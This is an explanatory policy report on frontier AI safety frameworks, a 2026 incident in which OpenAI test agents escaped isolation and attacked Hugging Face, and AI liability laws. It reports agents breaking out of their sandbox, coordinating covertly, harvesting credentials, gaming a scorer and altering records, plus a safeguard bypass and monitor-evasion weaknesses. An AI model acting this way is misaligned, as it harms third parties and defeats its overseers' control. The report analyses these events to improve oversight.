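A small effect could still matter. If AI raised a novice's chance of success from 5% to 7%, a trial of this size would almost certainly not detect the increase, but it would mean 20 more successes among 1,000 novices who seriously tried.

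### How companies set their thresholds

Developers write down capability thresholds in advance, specifying which protections they must add if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies that had published such policies in 2025. The table compares Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025. According to Axios, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework.

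| | Anthropic, version 3 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower biological threshold | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of weapon | High: helps novices make known threats |
| Upper biological threshold | CB-2: can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons as harmful as COVID-19 | Critical: helps experts create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat without human help |
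| Cyber thresholds | None | High: makes large-scale attacks much easier; Critical: can attack many well-defended systems without human help |
| If competitors are less careful | Promises to delay only in limited cases | May relax its requirements, but must say so publicly |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group |

It is often unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the quick biological tests, so it can no longer argue that they lack the knowledge to be dangerous. But passing the tests doesn't prove that the models are dangerous either. Anthropic has responded by adding safeguards whenever it couldn't rule out that a model needed them, as it did with its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. This is sensible when the burden of a safeguard is fairly small. It also means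 that the claim that its models are safe now depends on the safeguards. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes this change across the industry.

### Opus 5.5 and the second biological threshold

Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. That means it might significantly help a science graduate make a known kind of weapon, but it couldn't replace a leading specialist in designing a new one.

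CB-2 concerns whether a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities could use the model for work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading experts. Nobody can ethically test this by asking a team to build a weapon, so Anthropic has to infer the answer from tests of separate steps, and reasonable experts could disagree about it.

Anthropic also defines the CB-2 threshold. Before May 2026, the threshold concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic called the new wording a clarification, but a model that made such a team much more effective without replacing a leading specialist might have crossed the old threshold and wouldn't cross the new one.

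If a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. The much stricter safeguards at this level, including the security standard described earlier, are only recommendations for the industry as a whole. The finding that Opus 5.5 fell short of CB-2 therefore spared Anthropic some extra work, but probably didn't decide whether the company could release the model.

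### Astra and the critical cyber threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. In *Path to Astra*, on 1 September, the company named Astra its first model at that level. It began releasing the model two days later.

The version that OpenAI released to the public refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. This makes sense for cyber tools because the people who find a flaw can fix it before attackers learn of it. But it depends on OpenAI choosing its testers well and on the public version's refusals being hard to bypass.

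OpenAI's April 2025 framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. This rule is stronger than any in Anthropic's current policy on biological weapons, but it still lets OpenAI decide what counts as adequate and whether its safeguards meet that standard.

Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, although its models also raise concerns about cyber attacks. It released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and on 12 June the US government restricted foreigners' access to the model because someone had found a way past its cyber safeguards. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreigners, so it had to withdraw the model from everyone. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic fixed the problem.

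### The promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3 of its policy dropped that promise. Anthropic's main reason is that it might fall behind less careful rivals, which is also the reason it gives for not promising stronger security by itself. It adds that the evidence of danger was too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act, and that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. It could have kept the promise by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

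The argument has some merit, because a pause by one company doesn't remove a danger that its competitors also create. But a promise to stop is most useful when stopping would hurt the company, since a company needs no promise to do what already suits it. Anthropic itself says its old policy led it to build better classifiers. It now relies on public goals that it calls nonbinding. It met one of them early, with the automated testing system, but that doesn't show what it would do if a goal conflicted with a product launch.

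Anthropic still makes two promises to delay, one if it has a clear lead over its competitors and the other if all its leading competitors have strong safeguards. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. A model could therefore cross CB-2 without triggering either promise. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too.

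In November, Anthropic voluntarily postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei said no incident had prompted this. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

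Critics had already included the dropped promise in a larger complaint about Anthropic. In thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin lists it alongside the company's heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei answered with costly steps Anthropic had taken for safety, including its strict biological filters and an earlier delay of its Mythos model. His examples, like the November delay, are evidence that Anthropic's leaders care about safety, but they don't show what would constrain the company under different leaders.

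### If the company's incentives changed

If a careful developer ran short of money, or investors replaced its chief executive with someone who thought the danger was exaggerated, the company would probably cut monitoring first, because it is expensive and its false alarms annoy customers. Staff could switch it off without outsiders noticing. The Next Web has already reported that Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off. The new chief executive could also approve more customers for access and have the model trained a little more to remove its refusals.

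Filtering the training data would be the longest-lasting safeguard, because engineers would have to put the missing knowledge back into the model to undo it. That takes deliberate work and involves more people who might object. Filtering also offers some protection if a thief copies the weights. But the company could stop filtering when it trains its next model.

Written policies are easy to change too. Anthropic revised version 3 of its policy four times in under five months. Some revisions gave outsiders more influence. For example, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, can now demand an outside review of the company's risk assessments, and any reviewers need the trust's approval. The board must approve changes to the policy itself, but the trust only has to be consulted.

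Anthropic has mostly judged its safeguards by expected harm. In May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard. It argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users reaching an unguarded model, that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this, and that the few employees capable of theft made little difference. The exclusion may have been a good use of a limited budget, but it leaves a gap under the robustness standard because no safeguard would be designed to stop those employees.

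The US government's restriction on Fable 5 was more robust in this sense, because Anthropic couldn't overrule it. However, somebody also needs to check a government's power to withdraw a product from everyone within days.

### Defences outside the model

An attacker who wants to release a virus needs genetic material, equipment and somewhere to work, as well as advice. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Some people would rather invest in this kind of defence because it works whichever model the attacker used, and even if he used none.

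Chatbot safeguards miss dangers from specialised biological AI tools. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguards. Of the best-performing tools, 23% had high potential for misuse, and most of those were fully open source.

Suppose half of all would-be attackers use a well-protected chatbot and half use something else. Even perfect safeguards on the chatbot would stop half of the attacks, and fewer if the people it refused went elsewhere. Screening that caught 80% of dangerous orders would stop 80% of the attacks. With both, 10% would get through if nobody switched to another tool.

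Screening DNA orders has gaps too. Laboratories can buy machines that make DNA on a bench, with no supplier to check the order. Screening against a list of known threats may also miss a new design. A capable AI might help produce one, so a failure in the chatbot's safeguards makes a failure in the screening more likely. Both defences are therefore worth keeping, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) treats measures across society as a complement to safeguards on models. But if a government has little influence over AI developers, screening is probably the better place to start, because it doesn't depend on their goodwill.

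A cyberattacker needs only a computer and a connection, so there is no equivalent of the DNA supplier to block an attack. The main outside defence is to repair vulnerable systems before attackers exploit them. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report calls for stronger critical infrastructure. Developers can help by giving defenders early access to their best models, as Anthropic does through Project Glasswing, which it has extended to about 150 more organisations. Amodei said Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and that other companies were finding them on a similar scale. A hospital or water company would have far fewer engineers to fix even a fraction of that number.

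## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could attack computers, and switched off many of its safeguards against misuse to measure their full ability. The models were running as agents, which carry out long tasks without supervision. Some got out of their isolated test environment, and about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Between 11 and 13 July about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and took control of part of its systems.

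Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack anyone, but staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks. The table is based on the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of incident response still didn't know about the board in early July |
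| 27 June | An alert about suspicious network activity, which responders traced to agents in a cyber test | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Signs that someone had taken administrator control of an internal service | Took the service offline, fixed the known weaknesses and restarted cyber tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement, a day earlier, of a break-in | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
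| 19 July | A new alert about the same internal service | Began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Evidence linking the agents to the break-in | Told Hugging Face, and the public a day later |

The decision of 27 June is the hardest to excuse, because the responders already knew that the agents were passing messages through a service meant for something else. Apparently no rule required them to stop a test when agents behaved this way.

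On 5 July the responders treated the problem as a software fault. They closed the known holes, told the software's maker and let testing resume two days later. That would probably have been enough for an ordinary fault. But some of the agents came from a model that had trained while the message board existed, and by 8 July they had found another way to exchange messages.

Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files its agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while dealing with the attack. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI learned it was responsible.

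OpenAI blocked the test that day. By 23 July it thought it had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible, but on 29 July it found and stopped another version. It also paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned training runs were still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had restarted the largest of these runs on 28 August.

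### What the August reports found

OpenAI published its findings on 26 August. The same day, METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), produced with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

In each task, the agents had to find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a specified weakness in software. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

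The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden text without exploiting anything. But they had read that the automatic scorer would also check how they got it, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

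OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It admitted that it had run these tests without the protections in its commercial products and without the monitors that read the reasoning a model writes as it works. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI refined its monitoring methods by studying this incident, so their success on it is weak evidence that they would catch a different one.

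METR's report is the better evidence of what the agents did. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. It didn't allow them to assess its safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs, so the explanation of why staff missed the warnings comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

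METR's investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting them back. They say this affected some of their choices in drafting the report, although they stand by their conclusions. Air accident investigators don't need an airline's invitation, so they don't have this problem.

### How long it took to tell anyone

OpenAI discovered its role nine days after the attack began and told Hugging Face the same day. Other disclosures in 2026 were much slower.

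ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions that the affair led to further admissions, including the hacking of an Australian government website. The site was a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agents got access in June and OpenAI discovered it in August. The Australian government heard about it on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the agents got in and at least ten days after OpenAI found out.

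On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The earliest breach was in April, so the public learned of it at least three months later.

The disclosure in July was probably faster partly because Hugging Face had noticed the attack and announced it. OpenAI could compare the public report with its own evidence, and each company could confirm the other's findings. A victim that doesn't notice an attack has to wait for the developer to check its records and decide to tell them.

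Once OpenAI did look for unauthorised activity by its agents, it found enough that by 23 October it had notified more than 100 organisations, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested that claim yet, and the two figures count different things, but both suggest that the public would have been badly misled if it had heard only about incidents that victims discovered.

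Incident reporting can therefore prevent harm as well as record it. A report lets victims change their passwords, and it can warn other developers about behaviour that their own models may share. It also provides evidence about the early steps towards a catastrophe. METR wants companies to log all such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the investigation (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). When reporting is voluntary, the company chooses what to disclose and when, which is one reason some governments now require reports by law.

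### A second escape and a second pause

On 20 September, less than a month after the August reports, an OpenAI research model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It resumed on 1 October, but didn't announce this until 23 October.

OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet and contact agents they weren't supposed to. OpenAI fixed the flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is only partly reassuring, because the agents in July had worked on hard problems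 for days and might have managed to exploit a more difficult route.

During a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood had also found new weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes when they published the findings on 22 October.

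OpenAI alone decided when each pause should begin and end. The pauses were more than symbolic, since they delayed the company's work and the September pause exposed faults. But nobody outside the company had to approve the repairs before training restarted.

OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision was sensible, but a check before release wouldn't have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, his summary of the METR report, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved.

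### Safety cases before training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes a check at an earlier stage. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company accepts that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of ability can bring unexpected behaviour.

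A safety case for the July tests might have rested on three claims: that agents couldn't reach the internet, that staff would notice if one did, and that staff could then stop it. The first had already been disproved in late May, when an agent got out. If testing had depended on that claim in writing, the team that saw the agent get out would have had a clear reason to tell whoever had approved the testing. Prompting such reports may be the main benefit of a safety case, even if nobody can yet calculate the remaining risk.

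The weakness is that the developer could write the safety case, judge it and then decide whether new evidence undermined it. A manager who wants the training run to finish has a reason to treat an escape as a minor exception. OpenAI agreed in November to give four outside organisations access to its systems, but a safety case would restrain the company more if one of those organisations could reject it.

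OpenAI described its new safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. It now trains frontier models without a live internet connection and places several barriers between them and other systems. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff can also use a system called Control Room to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* adds that this control is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team having its own off switch.

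This is an improvement on July, when OpenAI was still finding models to shut down nine days after it learned what had happened. But the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order, and nobody ordered a lasting stop between late May and 19 July.

A model is harder to contain once OpenAI lets its staff use it, because it may then have access to the internet and to the company's code and internal messages. At that point OpenAI relies more on the model's training and on monitoring, so the strongest barriers are in place for only part of the time a model runs inside the company.

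Around the beginning of December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further, proposing that developers prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold would focus on whether people could still monitor the models, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

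### A rehearsal for takeover, or a badly run test?

Christiano, an AI researcher who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, takes the most alarming view of the attack. He gave three lectures on AI takeover in a personal capacity. In Rob Wiblin's summary of them, the attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The agents got out, recruited others, gathered passwords and eventually controlled the computers running their tests. It differed mainly in that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles and didn't aim to take over completely.

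Christiano argues more broadly that when developers reward models for high scores, the models learn to pursue high scores and to cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating they catch, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. He thinks a more capable model trained this way might treat people who could lower its score or switch it off as obstacles.

Sceptics think this interpretation makes too much of a badly run test. An article in Breakthrough Journal points out that OpenAI gave the agents impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing power and a poorly secured environment, after rewarding similar cheating during training. It argues that the agents repeated tactics that had worked before, many of which human hackers have used for decades, and that there is little evidence they acted of their own volition. It compares such tests to test flights, which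 push an aircraft to extremes to find out where it will fail. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, also thought the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" and was cautiously finding out what it could do.

The comparison with test flights isn't entirely reassuring, since test pilots don't expect to damage other people's property. But the two sides agree on most of the facts. Christiano also blames the training, and his argument doesn't depend on the agents being conscious or malicious. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the behaviour will disappear when developers fix their tests or return in more dangerous forms as models improve.

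The transcripts contain evidence for both sides. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but carried on, while others refused to take part. Some stopped working on their own tasks and gathered passwords and access for the group. Agents also tried to alter records of their actions, but Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and that most of the tampering was meant to fool the scorer.

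OpenAI's follow-up experiments favour the sceptics. When OpenAI gave the models the instructions and software that surround them in its products, their tendency to break into outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold. These results are preliminary and come from a repeat of the same test. The September escape fits both accounts, because someone had misconfigured the barrier and a model found and exploited the error.

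Testers could get better evidence by varying one condition at a time in a properly isolated environment. They could give the same model solvable tasks, impossible tasks, and impossible tasks that it could abandon without losing marks. The results would favour the sceptics' explanation if the model broke out only when it had no other way to score, and Christiano's if it collected passwords that it didn't need for a solvable task.

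Testers could also tell an agent that a person was about to end its run and see whether it tried to stop them. This would directly test for one of the two things missing in July. Developers could also train a model not to cheat, then examine it with monitors not used in the training. A model that had learned only to evade the training monitors should do worse under the new ones.

### Which safeguards failed together

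OpenAI's own lesson was that safeguards need to be independent of one another. Several of them weren't.

OpenAI kept its agents off the internet but let them download software through an internal service. That service was connected to the internet, and many agents shared it. OpenAI relied on this one service to separate agents from both the internet and one another, so both barriers failed when agents learned to misuse it.

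OpenAI ran the tests without several other safeguards it normally uses. It had a good reason to turn off the filters that block hacking, because they would have hidden the models' abilities. But it also left out the instructions that discourage harmful actions, the second model that reviews risky steps, and the monitors that read the agents' reasoning. The monitors, at least, could have stayed on, because they can watch a test without affecting its results.

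The human checks also shared a weakness. The team that saw the problem in May, the on-call staff in June and the responders in July each dealt with their own part of it, and nobody was responsible for putting the parts together. OpenAI has since said it needs clearer rules about who must respond and who can stop a run.

The agents' ability to share discoveries made all this worse. METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If 20,000 agents each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out, about 20 would find one. If better safeguards made each agent a hundred times less likely to succeed, there would still be an 18% chance that at least one did ($1 - 0.99999^{20000}$). One might be enough if it could tell the others how to get out, so separating the agents matters as much as improving each agent's behaviour.

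### What the robustness standard would have required

A risk estimate based on OpenAI's earlier models would have been too low for its later ones. In a July post about another internal model, OpenAI wrote that earlier models had stopped when they reached the limits of their environment, while the new one often kept trying. Before the summer, OpenAI could therefore reasonably have thought that an escape was unlikely.

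To meet the robustness standard, OpenAI would have had to get people or other models to attack the test environment before the tests, as it did in September. It would also have needed separate barriers, so that control of one internal service didn't give access to everything else, and monitors that stayed on whenever it switched other safeguards off. All this would have delayed research, and OpenAI says its new measures have delayed it at considerable cost. But the monitors already existed, so extending them to the riskiest tests would probably have been one of the easier steps.

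It would also have needed a rule that stopped a test by default. In June the test continued because nobody decided to stop it. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alert of 27 June was genuine, so if it had counted as one of the most severe, this rule should have stopped the test two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

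## Laws written for catastrophic AI risk

OpenAI wrote its new rule for severe alerts itself and could drop it at any time, whereas a company can't easily undo a law. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws that explicitly address catastrophes from frontier AI, though these laws leave developers considerable freedom to decide what counts as safe.

### What counts as a catastrophe

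California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
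- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois copied this definition almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere.

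The definition sets a numerical threshold only for severity, so developers have to decide for themselves how likely a risk must be to count as "material". On a plain reading, it also fails to cover a criminal who closely supervises an AI system while it shuts down a power grid. That attack fits none of the three categories, because it has human oversight and the AI is obeying its user. A chief executive who seized power with obedient robots would probably fall outside the definition too. All three laws also exclude lawful activity of the federal government.

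The EU AI Act is broader and sets no minimum number of deaths. It defines systemic risk as a risk from the most advanced general-purpose models that significantly affects the EU market, either through a model's reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale. The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply, lists four risks they must always consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. But the Act doesn't apply to AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't restrain a head of state with a robot army either.

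### Who has to do what

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety plan and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| Models covered | More than $10^{26}$ operations in training | Same as California | Same as California | Presumed above $10^{25}$ operations |
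| Who has the main duties | Developers with revenue over $500 million a year | Same as California | Same as California | Developers of any covered model on the EU market |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Outside scrutiny | Developer must describe how it uses outside assessors | Same as California | Annual independent audit | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; the Commission can run its own tests |
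| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state laws require large developers to publish a safety plan, called a frontier AI framework. The plan must explain how the company sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards and protects unreleased model weights from both insiders and outsiders. Developers must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from using models inside the company. This last duty is useful because OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

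The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds a register. From 2027, a large developer must have a disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in the state, and must renew it every two years. The fine for operating without one is $1,000 a day. The statement mostly lists owners and contact details, and the Act doesn't mention any power to reject one because a model is dangerous, so renewal is a weaker check than Hamilton's two-year limit on army funding.

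The state reporting rules might not have covered the Hugging Face attack. Under SB 53, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke the deception. OpenAI's agents were in a test designed to provoke hacking, and they mostly tampered with records to fool the scorer, so lawyers could argue either way about whether this category applies. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. That makes the reports less useful as warnings, because the state may not hear about the near misses it could learn most from.

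### Following a plan or having a good one

The three states can fine a developer for breaking its own safety plan, which makes voluntary promises more reliable. But the developer writes the plan and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If the published plan let the chief executive remove a model's filters without anyone's approval, doing so would not breach the plan.

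These laws therefore don't meet the robustness standard. They may even discourage ambitious plans, since a company that promises less has less to be fined for. When Anthropic replaced some of its promises with nonbinding goals in February 2026, it gave other reasons, but laws like SB 53 reward that choice.

Legislators had considered going further. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor vetoed it in 2024. The first version of New York's RAISE Act contained a similar ban. It also required a protocol specifying protections against critical harm, but New York later replaced the protocol with a plan like the one California requires, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

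A ban on unreasonable risk would have been close to the expected-harm standard, because courts usually judge reasonableness by weighing the probability and severity of harm against the burden of preventing it. However, the ban would have required the developer to meet someone else's standard of reasonable care, whereas the present laws leave that judgement mainly to the developer.

Of the three states, Illinois restrains developers the most. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is the first to require independent audits. A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before the final vote gives the auditor access to unredacted documents and forbids the auditor and developer to have a financial interest in each other. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the findings. The auditor must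 also assess whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority.

A chief executive who secretly stopped following the plan would therefore have to deceive an auditor as well as her own staff. But the auditor only checks whether the company follows its plan and meets its other duties under the Act, so a developer that carefully follows a bad plan could get a good report. California dropped audits from SB 53, though a draft described by the California State Assembly would have required them annually from 2030.

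### Acceptable risk and margins for error

The EU's AI Act requires more, obliging developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way to show compliance. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* confirms that Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed.

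According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the Code requires a developer to set measurable criteria for how much of each risk is acceptable and to explain its choice. It may develop, release or use a model only if the risks meet those criteria. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose the level themselves but must fix it in advance, so they can't quietly raise it when a launch is due.

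The criteria must also include a safety margin that allows for improvements in the model after testing, capabilities the tests miss, and safeguards that someone might bypass or disable.

Suppose a developer decides a model is unacceptable if it lets 20% of novices complete a dangerous laboratory task. In tests, 12% succeed. If better prompting could have raised that figure by half, and further training might raise it by another quarter, the true figure could be 22.5% ($12\% \times 1.5 \times 1.25$). The developer should treat the model as over the limit, even though the measured result was well below it.

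This resembles the fixed probability limits in aviation, except that the FAA sets its own limit for catastrophic failures, while the EU lets each developer choose one. The Code's limits also usually describe what a model can do rather than how often a catastrophe might happen, which is sensible because capabilities are easier to measure.

Allowing for the possibility that someone switches off safeguards comes close to the robustness standard. So does the European Commission's power under the Act to require a developer to add safeguards or withdraw a model from the EU market. A developer can't avoid these requirements by rewriting its plan. But the Commission would normally have to find the problem first, and withdrawing a model wouldn't recover stolen copies.

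### When breaking the rule is cheaper

Suppose a developer could save $5 million by delaying a safeguard for three months, and there is a 50% chance that California would find out and win in court. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, so the expected fine is at most $500,000. The developer would save at least $4.5 million on average, and at least $4 million even if it were certain to be fined.

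If the delay adds a 1% chance of a billion-dollar disaster, the expected harm to the public is $10 million, or 20 times the expected fine. In general, if $q$ is the chance of detection, $F$ the fine and $S$ the saving, a fine deters a company that cares only about money if

$$q \times F > S.$$

Here the fine would have to exceed $10 million, the maximum in California's bill before the legislature cut it to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York also cut its maximum fines by 90%. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

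The EU's maximum fine is much larger. For a company with worldwide turnover of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, so even a 1% chance of paying it would outweigh the saving. But the Commission can impose less than the maximum, and it must show that the company acted "intentionally or negligently", according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

The calculation somewhat understates the deterrent effect of the state laws, because states might treat one lapse as several violations, and a public lawsuit could drive away a developer's customers. But if bad publicity is the main deterrent, it will work best on companies that already care about their reputation for safety.

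### Losses larger than the company

In addition to any fines, people harmed by a model can sue its developer under ordinary law. But a company can't pay more than it has, so the threat of damages can't fully deter it from risking losses greater than its assets.

A government might value the loss from a catastrophe that kills ten million people at $100 trillion. If the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss to the public is $10 billion a year. A developer worth $50 billion can lose only $50 billion, so its expected loss is $5 million a year. A safeguard that cost $100 million a year and halved the chance would save the public $5 billion a year but shareholders only $2.5 million, so they would have no financial reason to buy it. Awarding larger damages wouldn't help, because the company would already be bankrupt. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

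The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a way around this problem. When a developer causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, courts would add punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked. The developer would then pay while it still could. The Hugging Face attack might be such a case, but a court would have to estimate how close the attack came to something worse, which experts disagree about.

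### The nuclear insurance pool

The United States faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when companies wouldn't build nuclear power stations because a serious accident could bankrupt them and private insurers wouldn't cover the whole risk. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which has required two layers of private cover since the 1970s.

Each nuclear site must carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owner of every commercial reactor in the country must contribute up to roughly $158 million per reactor, before a small surcharge. With about 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions together provide around $16 billion. After a sufficiently serious accident, victims don't have to prove that the operator was negligent. In return, the industry's liability is capped at that combined amount, and Congress decides whether to pay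 any more.

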